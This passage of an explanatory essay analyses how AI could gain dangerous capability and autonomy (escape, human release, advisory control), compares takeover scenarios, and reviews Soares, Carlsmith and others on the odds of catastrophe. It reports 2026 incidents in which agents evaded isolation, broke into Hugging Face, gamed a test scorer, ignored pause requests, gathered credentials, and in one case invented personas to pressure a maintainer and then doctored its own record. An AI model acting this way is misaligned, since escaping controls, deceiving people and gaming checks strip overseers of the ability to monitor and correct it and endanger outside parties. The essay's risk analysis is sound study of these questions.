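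That depends on what the leader could do with its advantage in three months. Better software does not immediately become better weapons or factories, and rivals could steal the leader's models in the meantime. But people who rely on competition to keep AI in check should not assume that a lead of a few months will always be small.

### One dangerous skill

An AI could also become dangerous without being exceptional at most things. Sotala calls a skill a crucial capability if an AI good enough at it could cause a catastrophe. The level of skill needed depends on the defenses in place. Skill at developing biological weapons, for example, is less dangerous in a world that can detect outbreaks and make vaccines quickly. An AI would need to outperform people only in the dimensions of intelligence that matter for an attack, which is also a reply to critics who call superintelligence a confused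 notion because intelligence has many dimensions.

Sotala discusses three such skills: cyberattack, biological warfare and social manipulation. For each, we can ask how close it comes to ten million deaths.

**Cyberattack.** Human attackers have already caused widespread disruption. In 2017 the WannaCry program infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted health care. In December 2015, an attack on three electrical substations in Ukraine cut off power to about half the homes in a region of 1.3 million people. But when Sotala wrote his chapter, nobody had recorded a cyberattack that directly caused deaths. Even if everyone in the Ukrainian homes that lost power had died, the total would have been about 650,000, one fifteenth of his threshold.

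AI has become much better at this since then. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model because preliminary evidence suggested that it might have reached "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in the company's safety framework. In July, agents had compromised the company's own research systems. These are serious warnings about what AI can break into, but we can't infer from them how many people an attack could kill. A break-in is deadly only if it cuts off something people need, such as electricity, water or medical care, for long enough. To kill ten million people, an attacker would probably have to keep essential services shut down across several large countries while engineers tried to restore them.

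**Biological warfare** is the skill that could reach the threshold of ten million deaths most directly, because a disease can spread by itself. A pandemic that infected a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people, would reach it if 1.25% of them died. The Soviet Union could produce 90 to 100 tons of modified smallpox virus a year. Sotala concludes that people could have caused a disaster of this size without superhuman abilities, and that the values of the people in charge have prevented one.

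The Soviet program had the laboratories, materials and staff of a superpower. An AI that knew how to design a disease would lack these and would still need somebody to make and release it. Its knowledge would be most dangerous if it reached people who already had some of these resources. Limiting access to laboratories and materials could therefore reduce the danger even if AI's knowledge of biology kept improving.

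**Social manipulation.** Sotala cites a 2015 study in which a computer predicted people's personalities from their Facebook likes more accurately than their friends could. He also mentions press reports that the company Cambridge Analytica had used similar methods to influence the 2016 American election and the Brexit vote, but notes that others disputed these reports. Predicting someone's personality falls far short of controlling what that person does.

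Persuasion doesn't kill anyone directly, so how many deaths it causes depends on who is persuaded and what they can do. Sotala observes that persuading one person could be enough if that person were a head of state. An AI would have to win over someone with access to weapons of mass destruction, and probably also the people who carry out the orders. Influencing an election would be easier, but it would lead to millions of deaths only through what the winner did in office.

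An AI could also use one skill to make up for weakness in another. Sotala suggests that an AI good at manipulation could recruit people with the expertise it lacked, and that one good at hacking could find secrets to use for blackmail. A model that could not make a biological weapon might persuade or threaten someone who could. Tests that measure each skill separately may therefore underestimate what a model could do by combining them.

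## How AI could come to act on its own, and how the routes combine

An AI that could design a pandemic virus is much less dangerous if it can only answer questions from careful people who check its answers. To carry out an attack itself, it also needs autonomy, meaning the freedom to act in the world without effective human control. Many researchers have therefore proposed confining powerful AIs, or "boxing" them, by restricting what they can communicate with and affect. Sotala wrote his list of routes to autonomy for people who think such restrictions would remove the danger.

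### Two problems with confinement

Sotala argues that confining an AI works only if people solve both a technical problem and a social one. The technical problem is to build a box that holds the AI but still lets useful information out. An AI that nobody could communicate with would be safe but useless, and the AI might exploit any channel that makes it useful. The social problem is that the people in charge may loosen the restrictions or open the box, even if the AI could not have escaped on its own. If the box has a 90% chance of holding and the people in charge have an independent 90% chance of keeping it shut, the AI has an 81% chance of staying confined.

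The social problem also extends beyond any one laboratory, because a group that confines its AI perfectly achieves little if another group later builds a similar one and releases it.

Sotala describes three ways an AI could gain autonomy. It could escape, people could release it, or it could stay formally confined while people did whatever it advised.

### Escape

An AI might escape by manipulating someone into letting it out or by finding a technical weakness. Writers on the subject have been reluctant to promise that people could confine a mind much smarter than ours against its will. Sotala thought careful design might still work if the AI was itself motivated to stay confined and outside safeguards monitored it.

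In July 2026, both kinds of protection failed at OpenAI. The company was testing how well several of its models could break into software, and had tried to cut the AI agents off from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions. They set up an unapproved message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they obtained some private data. They also gained control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI found the activity through its security monitoring on July 19, eleven days after the agents began cooperating on the tests.

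Investigators from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Most already had the right answers, found by cheating, but expected the automatic scorer to detect this and reject them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer never made that check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

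This was an escape in Sotala's sense, through a technical weakness, because the agents defeated controls that OpenAI had set up to isolate them. Their aim was much smaller than in the classic takeover story. In June, METR (2026) had reported that agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, but that it knew of none taking extreme actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The July attack mostly fits that pattern, except that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. This resembles the drive to gather resources that Omohundro predicted, although the group's purpose was still to pass a test.

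OpenAI's account also helps explain why the two protections failed. During one of the training runs that produced the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behavior, which may have made the model more likely to do the same in the tests. OpenAI also ran the tests with fewer outside safeguards than it uses for its public products.

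People also missed chances to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27. The on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system, unintentionally erasing the agents' messages, and resumed testing. The agents soon built a new message board. The people leading the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although colleagues had seen some of it weeks earlier.

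Sotala's social problem is mostly about people who have a reason to loosen the controls. OpenAI's staff had the more ordinary difficulty of recognizing what they were looking at and telling the right colleagues, which better motives would not have fixed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced similar breakouts from test environments about a week apart, and that both companies paused some evaluations.

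### Access that people had granted

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. It gave agents a simulated computer network to break into and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

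In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI's security team noticed suspicious traffic on July 28 and shut down the tests within about an hour.

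AISI says this was not an escape. It had deliberately given the agents internet access to measure what they could do under realistic conditions, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. No agent tried to break into AISI's other systems. An agent did use social manipulation, one of Sotala's two means of escape, but it targeted outsiders and was already online. The incident therefore belongs with his second route, in which people give an AI freedom to act, although AISI meant to do so only for a test.

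One reason people might release an AI, according to Sotala, is confidence that it is too weak to be dangerous or that its values are safe. He noted that researchers in the 2010s connected many of their systems directly to the internet, which was reasonable because the systems were nowhere near general intelligence. He hoped that researchers would add safeguards as AI improved, but thought this would depend on each group's safety culture.

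AISI's explanation includes both forms of confidence. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because this had not seemed clearly necessary for models trained to behave well. AISI exists to look for dangerous behavior in AI, so less cautious organizations have probably made the same mistakes. This is good evidence that misplaced confidence leads people to give AIs too much freedom, but weaker evidence about full release, since AISI could still stop everything within an hour.

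### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

People who trust an AI's values could also deliberately hand it power, and in November 2026 leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether anyone should. In the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) attributed to some people inside Anthropic the idea that people should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against losing "agency and control".

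Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), he also accused rival executives of trading in slogans, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject.

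Nobody in this dispute released an AI, and all the executives who spoke up rejected a handover. But Axios reported that the idea has supporters close to the technology. When Sotala wrote his chapter, he had to imagine researchers who trusted an AI's values enough to release it.

Castro notes that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate whether machines should govern people from whether people should let machines do more of their work and make more of their decisions. Amodei firmly addresses the first question. But in Sotala's gradual route, people who oppose being governed by machines can still end up that way by repeatedly handing over more work and decisions. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September and that it speeds up the development of the next model. Amodei warned that this kind of self-improvement might need limits.

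### Profit and competition

The economic motive for release is the same pressure to automate that drives the gradual shift of power. According to Sotala, this pressure gives AIs more freedom when companies let existing systems control more or add systems with new abilities. Both happen at once when an improved system takes over a job people used to do, because the AI gains an ability and fewer people are left in the process to notice mistakes.

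His most detailed example is military. The United States wanted to move the operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop", where a person must order each attack, to "on the loop", where a person supervises and can intervene. Some systems that shoot down incoming missiles already gave their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala cites three reasons, from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, why governments would go further:

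- Remotely piloted drones need constant communication, which enemies can jam and which submarines may not have.
- Air combat is reaching the limits of human reaction time.
- Most drone flights are so boring that operators make mistakes, and training and paying them is expensive.

Only the second reason depends on machines fighting better than people, so an army could have good reasons to remove the operator even if the AI made worse decisions.

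The risk of a malfunction might make companies slower to put AI in charge, but Sotala replies that start-ups have less to lose than established companies and may use autonomous AI to overtake them. He also points to trading firms, which trust software with enormous sums. In 2012, Knight Capital lost $440 million because of a fault in its trading software. Firms knew such losses were possible but automated anyway because the potential profit was large enough. Knight Capital was risking mostly its own money. A company whose AI might harm the whole world would have even less reason to hold back, because it would suffer only a small part of the damage.

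American law might even allow an AI to run a company alone. Sotala cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argued that a person could register a limited liability company, sign an agreement that puts an AI in charge, and then withdraw. An investor could start many such companies with a little money each, risk only that money, and keep those that succeeded.

One reader of Sotala's 2016 post on single and multiple AIs argued that organizations will naturally keep people in the loop because they need to keep their systems in line with their own aims, and that the law could require it, as with aircraft autopilots. Sotala thought this would be hard if competitors were using more autonomous AIs that did not have to wait for slow humans, but easier with fewer AIs.

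This motive has the best evidence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they cannot safely slow down by themselves and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs seemed "absurd" to anyone who took the stakes seriously. People who say this and keep racing are under the pressure that Sotala described. Agents also do a growing share of the work at OpenAI and Anthropic.

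But so far, companies have given agents tasks that people choose, which is still short of releasing them. After the July break-in, OpenAI stopped the test runs and isolated the model mainly responsible. A company that had lost control of its AIs, or had become unable to work without them, could not have done this.

### Crime, ethics and desperation

For the remaining three motives, Sotala's chapter gives reasons why someone might release an AI but no example of anyone doing so. These motives are still conjecture, though some are more plausible than others.

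*Algorithmic Entities*, by the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki (2018), describes a criminal motive for letting algorithms control companies and similar legal bodies. If someone gives an autonomous AI a general goal, such as making a profit, and the AI decides on its own to commit a crime, prosecutors might be unable to convict its creator of that crime and might have to settle for a charge of recklessness. LoPucki thought this gap in liability would lead people to create companies run by AI. The creator could also remain anonymous while the entity opened bank accounts, rented property and signed contracts.

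LoPucki extended the argument to terrorism. People who plan a bombing risk their lives and freedom, but an algorithmic entity would risk only the money it spent. Sotala adds that most terrorist groups would not want to destroy the world, but a few might, such as environmental extremists who consider humanity harmful to the planet or religious extremists who think the world must end before anyone can be saved.

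Giving up all control of an AI makes more sense for a terrorist, who wants destruction and needs nothing back from it, than for an ordinary criminal who wants money. The criminal has a reason to keep control because they need a way to collect the money, which also gives the police something to trace.

Someone might release an AI because they think confining it is unethical. Philosophers such as David Gunkel have asked whether machines could have moral rights. Sotala suggests that designers might come to see an AI as something like their child and feel that it deserves to act freely in society, even if they know it cannot suffer.

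The last motive comes from the economist James Miller, who suggested that someone close to death, from illness or because they were losing a war, might release an AI they knew to be dangerous. A dying person who cares only about their own survival, and who thinks releasing the AI would raise their chance of surviving from 1% to 5%, will release it even if it is likely to kill everyone else. A head of state losing a war is the most worrying case, since they might control a far more capable AI than any private person could.

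A single person with any of these motives could release a dangerous AI, so how much the motives matter depends on how many people have access to such an AI. While a few laboratories control the most capable models, a terrorist or a sympathetic philosopher has to get past everyone else who works there. That protection may not last, because OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. A person who can download a model can release it without persuading anyone else.

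### Formally confined but in effect deciding

In Sotala's third route, the AI stays confined and only gives advice, which people carry out. They may lack the time, motivation, intelligence or confidence to check its recommendations, especially if it has been right for years. In his example, a company's AI adviser has never been wrong, and no employee wants to risk their job by ignoring it. Sotala also cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky's observation that bureaucrats often follow procedures to the letter to avoid blame for mistakes, and following a machine's advice would protect them even better.

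People already defer to much simpler programs. Sotala cites the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who documented school systems that fired teachers because a statistical model rated them ineffective, and courts that gave longer sentences to people a model rated likely to reoffend. Some of those involved doubted the results and could suggest why a model might be wrong, but accepted them unless someone could clearly prove a mistake. Sotala also gives the example of a robot that points out enemy snipers to soldiers. If the soldiers trust it enough to shoot whenever it points, it makes little difference whether a person or the robot pulls the trigger.

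These are good examples of the human side of this route. The models that rated teachers had no plans of their own, so they are no evidence of whether an AI would use people's trust to gain power. An AI adviser that wanted power would also have to give useful advice for a long time before anyone trusted it that much.

More recently, METR's investigators also could not check everything themselves. They had about 1,300 extremely long records of what individual agents had done and no practical way to read them all, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They knew these agents were often unreliable and said so in their report. As AI does more, more people will be in this position.

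### One AI or many

So far, each route has involved the AIs of one developer. Sotala thought that a single AI could determine the outcome if it gained a decisive advantage very soon after its creation, or if one research group stayed far ahead of all the others. He considered a long lead unlikely because companies were competing fiercely. Philosophers such as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a future shaped by one superintelligence a unipolar outcome.

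There could be many AIs if several developers succeeded at about the same time, or if one developer built AIs for different purposes. An AI might also copy itself without giving the copies its own goals. In Sotala's analysis, copies that share goals count as one AI, but he admitted that the difference between a group of cooperating AIs and one AI with many parts may be a matter of degree.

OpenAI's agents in July illustrate his difficulty well. They came from a few models, divided up the work and passed on what they learned. According to METR, some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. But they also interfered with each other's work, and some ignored requests to pause.

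More AIs mean more chances for something to go wrong. If every AI project had an independent 5% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance of at least one failure would be 40% with ten projects and 87% with forty. Successfully confining the first AI could increase the number of AIs, because it would give other projects time to catch up.

More AIs could also mean more defenders. Companies have long used software to detect intruders in computer networks, and Sotala cites several authors who think that AIs with human values could help protect us from AIs that lack them. If AI defenders stopped nine out of ten escaped AIs before they caused a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe with forty projects would fall from 87% to 18%. The defenders would have to stop more than 97% to bring it down to 5%, the chance with a single project.

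Sotala had two further doubts. Defenders have to stop every attack, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. And more AIs help only if enough of them have values like ours. If they were all much more capable than we are and pursued goals that had little to do with people, he thought humans would be "caught in the crossfire". Bostrom has also pointed out that even simple systems can interact in unexpected ways, as they did in the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden plunge in American share prices.

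Sotala's readers disagreed about whether a single powerful AI would be worse than several. One suggested that people distrust concentrated power because it corrupts humans, but that an AI with absolute power would not necessarily become a tyrant, and additional AIs might have worse values than the first. Another replied that corruption is only one reason to avoid a single dominant AI, since its makers would also have to get a very difficult problem exactly right the first time.

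The 2026 incidents provide more evidence of AIs cooperating in misbehavior than of AIs preventing it. At OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work separately took on each other's goals. At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used what it left. AISI credits ordinary security practice and human judgment, including the maintainer's refusal, with preventing worse outcomes. OpenAI now plans to use much more computing power to monitor its models' written reasoning and step in sooner. This monitoring would be a real test of automated defense, but it has not yet had to stop an AI that was trying to defeat it.

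### How the scenarios fit together

At the end of his chapter, Sotala puts all the alternatives into one table with five dimensions. Sotala's English summary lists them as follows.

| Dimension | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| AI's level of strategic advantage | Decisive; major |
| Capability threshold for turning against people | Anywhere from very low to very high |
| Source of capability | Individual takeoff (hardware overhang, speed explosion or intelligence explosion); collective takeoff; crucial capabilities (biological warfare, cyberattack, social manipulation or something else); gradual shift in power |
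| Way to autonomy | Escape (social manipulation or technical weakness); voluntary release (economic or competitive, criminal or terrorist, ethical or philosophical, desperation, confidence in its weakness, confidence in its values); confined but effectively in control |
| Number of AIs | One; several |

To build a scenario, a reader chooses an alternative from each row. Sotala gives four examples.

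| Scenario | Advantage | Threshold | Source of capability | Way to autonomy | AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Decisive | High | Intelligence explosion | Escape | One |
| The gradual takeover | Major | High | Gradual shift in power | Release for economic reasons | Several |
| The wars of the desperate AIs | Major | Low | Crucial capabilities | Escape | Several |
| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Decisive | High | Crucial capabilities | Confined but in control | One |

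The classic takeover has a high threshold because the AI waits until it expects to win.

In the gradual takeover, AIs gain power one function at a time, and upgrades make some of the initially narrow systems generally intelligent. Sotala lists only a major strategic advantage for this scenario, because the power is spread among several AIs.

In the "wars of the desperate AIs" scenario, many developers create many mediocre AIs, most of which do not share human values. Each AI suspects that a rival will soon become more capable, so some attack even though they will probably lose. People eventually contain all of the AIs, but some first use their special skills to do catastrophic damage.

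In the last scenario, Google starts to rely on an AI adviser for its strategy and product launches. The advice makes the company richer and more influential. The AI then nudges it toward increasingly questionable actions, and by the time others object, Google is too powerful to stop. Code that few people can understand quietly sabotages rival AI projects until Google dominates the world, without anyone ever releasing the AI. This is the only example in which a few crucial capabilities bring a decisive advantage, which is possible because the AI can use the resources of a giant company.

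The table also helps show how far real events have gone. The July break-in at OpenAI matches the wars of the desperate AIs in three columns: the agents had a crucial capability (cyberattack), they escaped, and there were many of them. But they had nothing like a major advantage, and they were trying to pass a test rather than defeat people or a rival AI. In the AISI incident, agents that had been freed because of misplaced confidence used cyberattack and social manipulation, a combination found in none of Sotala's four examples.

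If we count the threshold as either low or high, the table allows 2 × 2 × 9 × 9 × 2 = 648 combinations. Some make no sense, such as a collective takeoff by one AI. An AI needs at least one source of capability and at least one way to autonomy, so an AND gate joins those two rows, and OR gates join the alternatives within each. The number of AIs affects how likely the other conditions are, but is not itself a requirement.

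If engineers made escape impossible, they would remove two of the nine ways an AI could become autonomous, leaving 504 of the 648 combinations. This would reduce the risk only modestly if all the combinations were equally likely, but greatly if escape accounted for most of the danger. Sotala's table lists the possibilities but does not show which case is closer to the truth.

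## The stronger claim that safety needs the long chain

Sotala's table shows how AI could become dangerous, but not how likely people are to prevent it. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks they will probably fail, because survival depends on a long chain of things going right. In 2022 he answered people who thought he was confidently predicting an oddly specific disaster by saying that most possible outcomes end in ruin. He put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

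This claim is much stronger than Yudkowsky's argument that even a tiny chance of extinction is worth preparing for. Soares complained that several people had confused the two.

### What has to go right

Soares divided the requirements for survival into three groups.

| Area | What has to go right |
|---|---|
| The world | There is a way to use an early, safe AGI to stop other AGIs from destroying the world. A leading organization knows of it, accepts it and has time to carry it out. No government gets in the way. |
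| Alignment research | The researchers work closely with the people building AGI. They notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. They work productively, and the problems are ones that many people can tackle at once, or there is plenty of time. They do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. |
| The organization | The team cares about alignment in the right way. Managers can tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure. Staff notice warning signs and have enough influence to act on them. The team does not split up or leak its technology or its main insights. |

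Soares did not give a probability for each requirement, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose survival needs four independent conditions, each with a 60% chance of holding. All four hold about 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so someone who is mildly optimistic about every condition should still expect ruin. Soares's full list has 16 items, and if each had an independent 90% chance, they would all hold about 19% of the time.

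Soares called this a toy model and gave several reasons why the true chance of survival is higher than such a product. A civilization competent enough to meet one condition is more likely to meet the others. Some conditions can also substitute for each other; for example, a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run organization. And people might avoid the alignment problem altogether, perhaps by emulating human brains before anyone builds AGI. He still thought the chance of ruin was above 90%, not counting deliberate misuse.

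The chain is so hard to get through because Soares and his colleagues expect no second chance. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, thought people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but worried that they were not on course to solve it in time for the first critical try. With ten independent tries and a 13% chance of success on each, humanity would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who thinks people could survive their early failures can therefore accept every item on Soares's list and still be fairly optimistic.

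### Soares against Carlsmith

Soares (2021) had made part of this case a year earlier in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He praised Carlsmith's report but thought its estimate of about 5% was far too low, and he put his own numbers into the three-premise version of the argument.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build advanced, planning, strategically aware (APS) systems | 65% | 85% |
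| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
| The unsafe ones that people deploy cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% |

The last premise matters most. If Carlsmith had used Soares's figure for it and kept his others, his total would have risen from about 5% to 22%.

Soares thought people could fail at alignment even if it was not extraordinarily difficult, as long as it took longer than the time between the first team building AGI and someone deploying an unsafe one. He compared hoping that alignment will be easy to hoping that new code will have no bugs.

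He also expected few useful warnings. He thought only a narrow range of abilities would let an AI do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone, and developers might pass through that range quickly. If a warning did come, he thought people would fail to act on it. COVID-19 was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and he predicted that it would not end research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

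Carlsmith found the COVID-19 example fairly compelling, but replied that much smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had provoked strong reactions against nuclear power. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centers. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change people's minds, but thought AI was unlikely to fail at just that level.

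The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives some support to both Carlsmith and Soares. It was a warning from AIs far too weak to end civilization, as Carlsmith expected. But OpenAI paused one stage of training for only two weeks, which is closer to the response Soares predicted. The damage was far less than a trillion dollars, so the break-in is weak evidence of how governments would react to a real catastrophe.

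### Which side gets the chain

Soares also objected to the form of Carlsmith's argument, because people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to choose middling probabilities for each step. At 50% each, three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%. Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5%, which lies between the two, came more from the number of steps than from the evidence. When he estimated all six premises himself, he got 69%, compared with 77% with three premises. He took the drop as a sign that he was making the same mistake.

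Carlsmith had also restated his argument as a list of reasons why humanity might survive. Soares thought this changed nothing, because humanity survives if *any* of them holds, so giving each reason a middling probability pushes up the chance of survival. In both versions, catastrophe requires every step in the chain.

Soares wanted Carlsmith to also consider a chain for survival. His example had three conditions: at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a research community that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which would make survival 22.5% likely. Soares said these were not his own numbers.

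Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions. People might cope with less than 20 years, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity is certain to survive when all three conditions hold and has a 30% chance otherwise, its overall chance of survival is about 46%, twice the chain's estimate.

He also thought that some arguments really are chains, such as the prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack. In his view, a writer should find the structure that the subject actually has. Soares agreed in principle, but thought that survival was the outcome that required a long chain of things to go right.

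A later reviewer of Carlsmith's report shared some of Soares's worry. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith asks how people might avoid a catastrophe, when he should ask how they might reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Reaching that state is harder, since a world that has avoided disaster so far may still be in danger. The reviewer thought Carlsmith's framing probably leads readers to underestimate the risk.

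### A predictable ending without a predictable path

Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger gave his own version of the view in MIRI's 2023 *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He listed ten reasons for concern, including the power of general intelligence, the difficulty of inspecting AI systems and the lack of any serious response from the world. He thought people could deal with each difficulty separately, but that together they put humanity in a very dark situation. His conclusion could hold, he added, even if some claims on the list were false.

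Bensinger applied the same reasoning to takeoff. He expects an AI that can do science as well as people to surpass them quickly, because any one of several advantages, such as faster thinking, better mathematics or more hardware, would be enough. For AI to stay near the human level long enough for society to adapt, all of these advantages would have to be missing or slow to take effect.

He also quoted Jack Rabuck, who had listened to Dwarkesh Patel's four-hour interview with Yudkowsky. Rabuck thought the two were talking past each other because Patel treated human extinction as the end of a chain that would fail if any link broke, while Yudkowsky treated human survival that way. Patel kept asking for predictions about the steps along the way, and Yudkowsky could not give them because he thought that many paths lead to the same ending.

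*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) relies on this distinction. The book tells one detailed story in which a fictional AI brings about human extinction, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that events will unfold that way. They think the ending would be much the same if the details were different. A flaw in the story therefore does not refute the book's main argument.

We can sometimes predict an ending without predicting the path to it. A beginner who plays a chess champion can be sure of losing without knowing what moves the champion will make. But we know this because champions have beaten many beginners, whereas nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity. So Yudkowsky and Soares have to support their prediction with general arguments about what powerful AIs would want and be able to do, which Thorstad and others dispute.

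Bensinger did not think the chain settled the matter either. NASA usually launches rockets successfully, even though many things have to go right at once. A long list of requirements is a problem only if people are bad at meeting them, and people have little practice at meeting the requirements for AI safety.

In a conversation that Bensinger quotes, Aryeh Englander suggested to Yudkowsky that doubt about the whole picture should lower the estimate of risk. Other thoughtful people have models of the problem that imply much less risk, and he thought those models deserved some weight. Yudkowsky replied that uncertainty about how rockets work does not make a rocket more likely to land on target. He also said that optimists would turn up however bad the situation was, so their existence is no evidence of safety.

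Yudkowsky is right that confusion among engineers is a bad sign for a rocket. But Englander was unsure whether AI is like a rocket, and that kind of doubt matters. Someone who gives equal weight to a model with a 95% chance of ruin and one with a 5% chance should put the chance of ruin at 50%. To keep their estimate above 90%, Soares and Yudkowsky have to be confident that the more hopeful models are wrong.

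### What readers said to Soares

One commenter on Soares's 2022 post pointed out his unstated assumption that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. He and Carlsmith had differed most on this premise. Another participant defended it by arguing that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible. AlphaGo Zero overtook 2,500 years of human thought about the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. That is good evidence that AI can far surpass people at a game with fixed rules, but weaker evidence about a conflict that depends on factories, electricity and physical experiments.

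A second commenter complained that the post did not engage with informed counterarguments, such as that people might respond to a warning with a huge effort, that AGI might be further away than Soares thought, or that takeoff might be very slow. The reply was that the post was meant mainly for people who already knew MIRI was pessimistic but did not understand why it described the risk as disjunctive. Soares had discussed warnings, which he dismissed by pointing to the American response to COVID-19, but he did not address a slow takeoff. The post explains his view clearly but does much less to support it.

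### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, is the fullest attempt to list the ways humanity could survive. It starts from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each "survival story", one of these premises fails.

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
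- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that aims to destroy humanity.

They compare the stories to layers of Swiss cheese, in which a danger gets through only if the holes line up, so one working layer is enough to save humanity. Destruction here means extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It does not include AIs taking political control while leaving people a good deal of personal freedom.

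To estimate the risk, they multiply the chance that the first story fails by the chance that the second fails if the first has failed, and so on through all four. The method does not assume that the stories are independent. They calculate the result for several imaginary people, whose estimates of each story's success appear below.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
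|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of destruction | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ by a factor of nine on each story. Someone who gives every story between 5% and 25% gets a range of 32% to 81%. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, which does not follow from its own method.)

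Cappelen and colleagues think that the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight must have a combined 75% chance of working to keep the risk down to 5%.

They support this by raising difficulties for each story. AI has been improving steadily, and millions of human-level AIs in charge of weapons and much of the economy could be dangerous without any superintelligence. A ban would need world leaders to agree that AI is too dangerous, and then to cooperate even though each would gain by continuing to develop it. Powerful AIs are likely to compete with people for resources and control. Oversight has to work for thousands of years, so even small risks add up. If oversight had an independent 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting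 a thousand years.

A list of ways to survive is not necessarily reassuring, because each may depend on a chain of conditions. Suppose each of the four stories needs three independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met. Each story then has a 12.5% chance of happening, and if the stories are also independent of each other, there is a 59% chance that none of them happens.

### Whether the list is complete

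Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, observes that people debating AI usually assume that humanity will survive and then ask how it might not. Cappelen and colleagues start by assuming that humanity will be destroyed and ask what could prevent it. They want skeptics to explain how humanity will survive, not only criticize stories about disaster. That is a fair demand, but neither starting assumption is evidence about what will happen.

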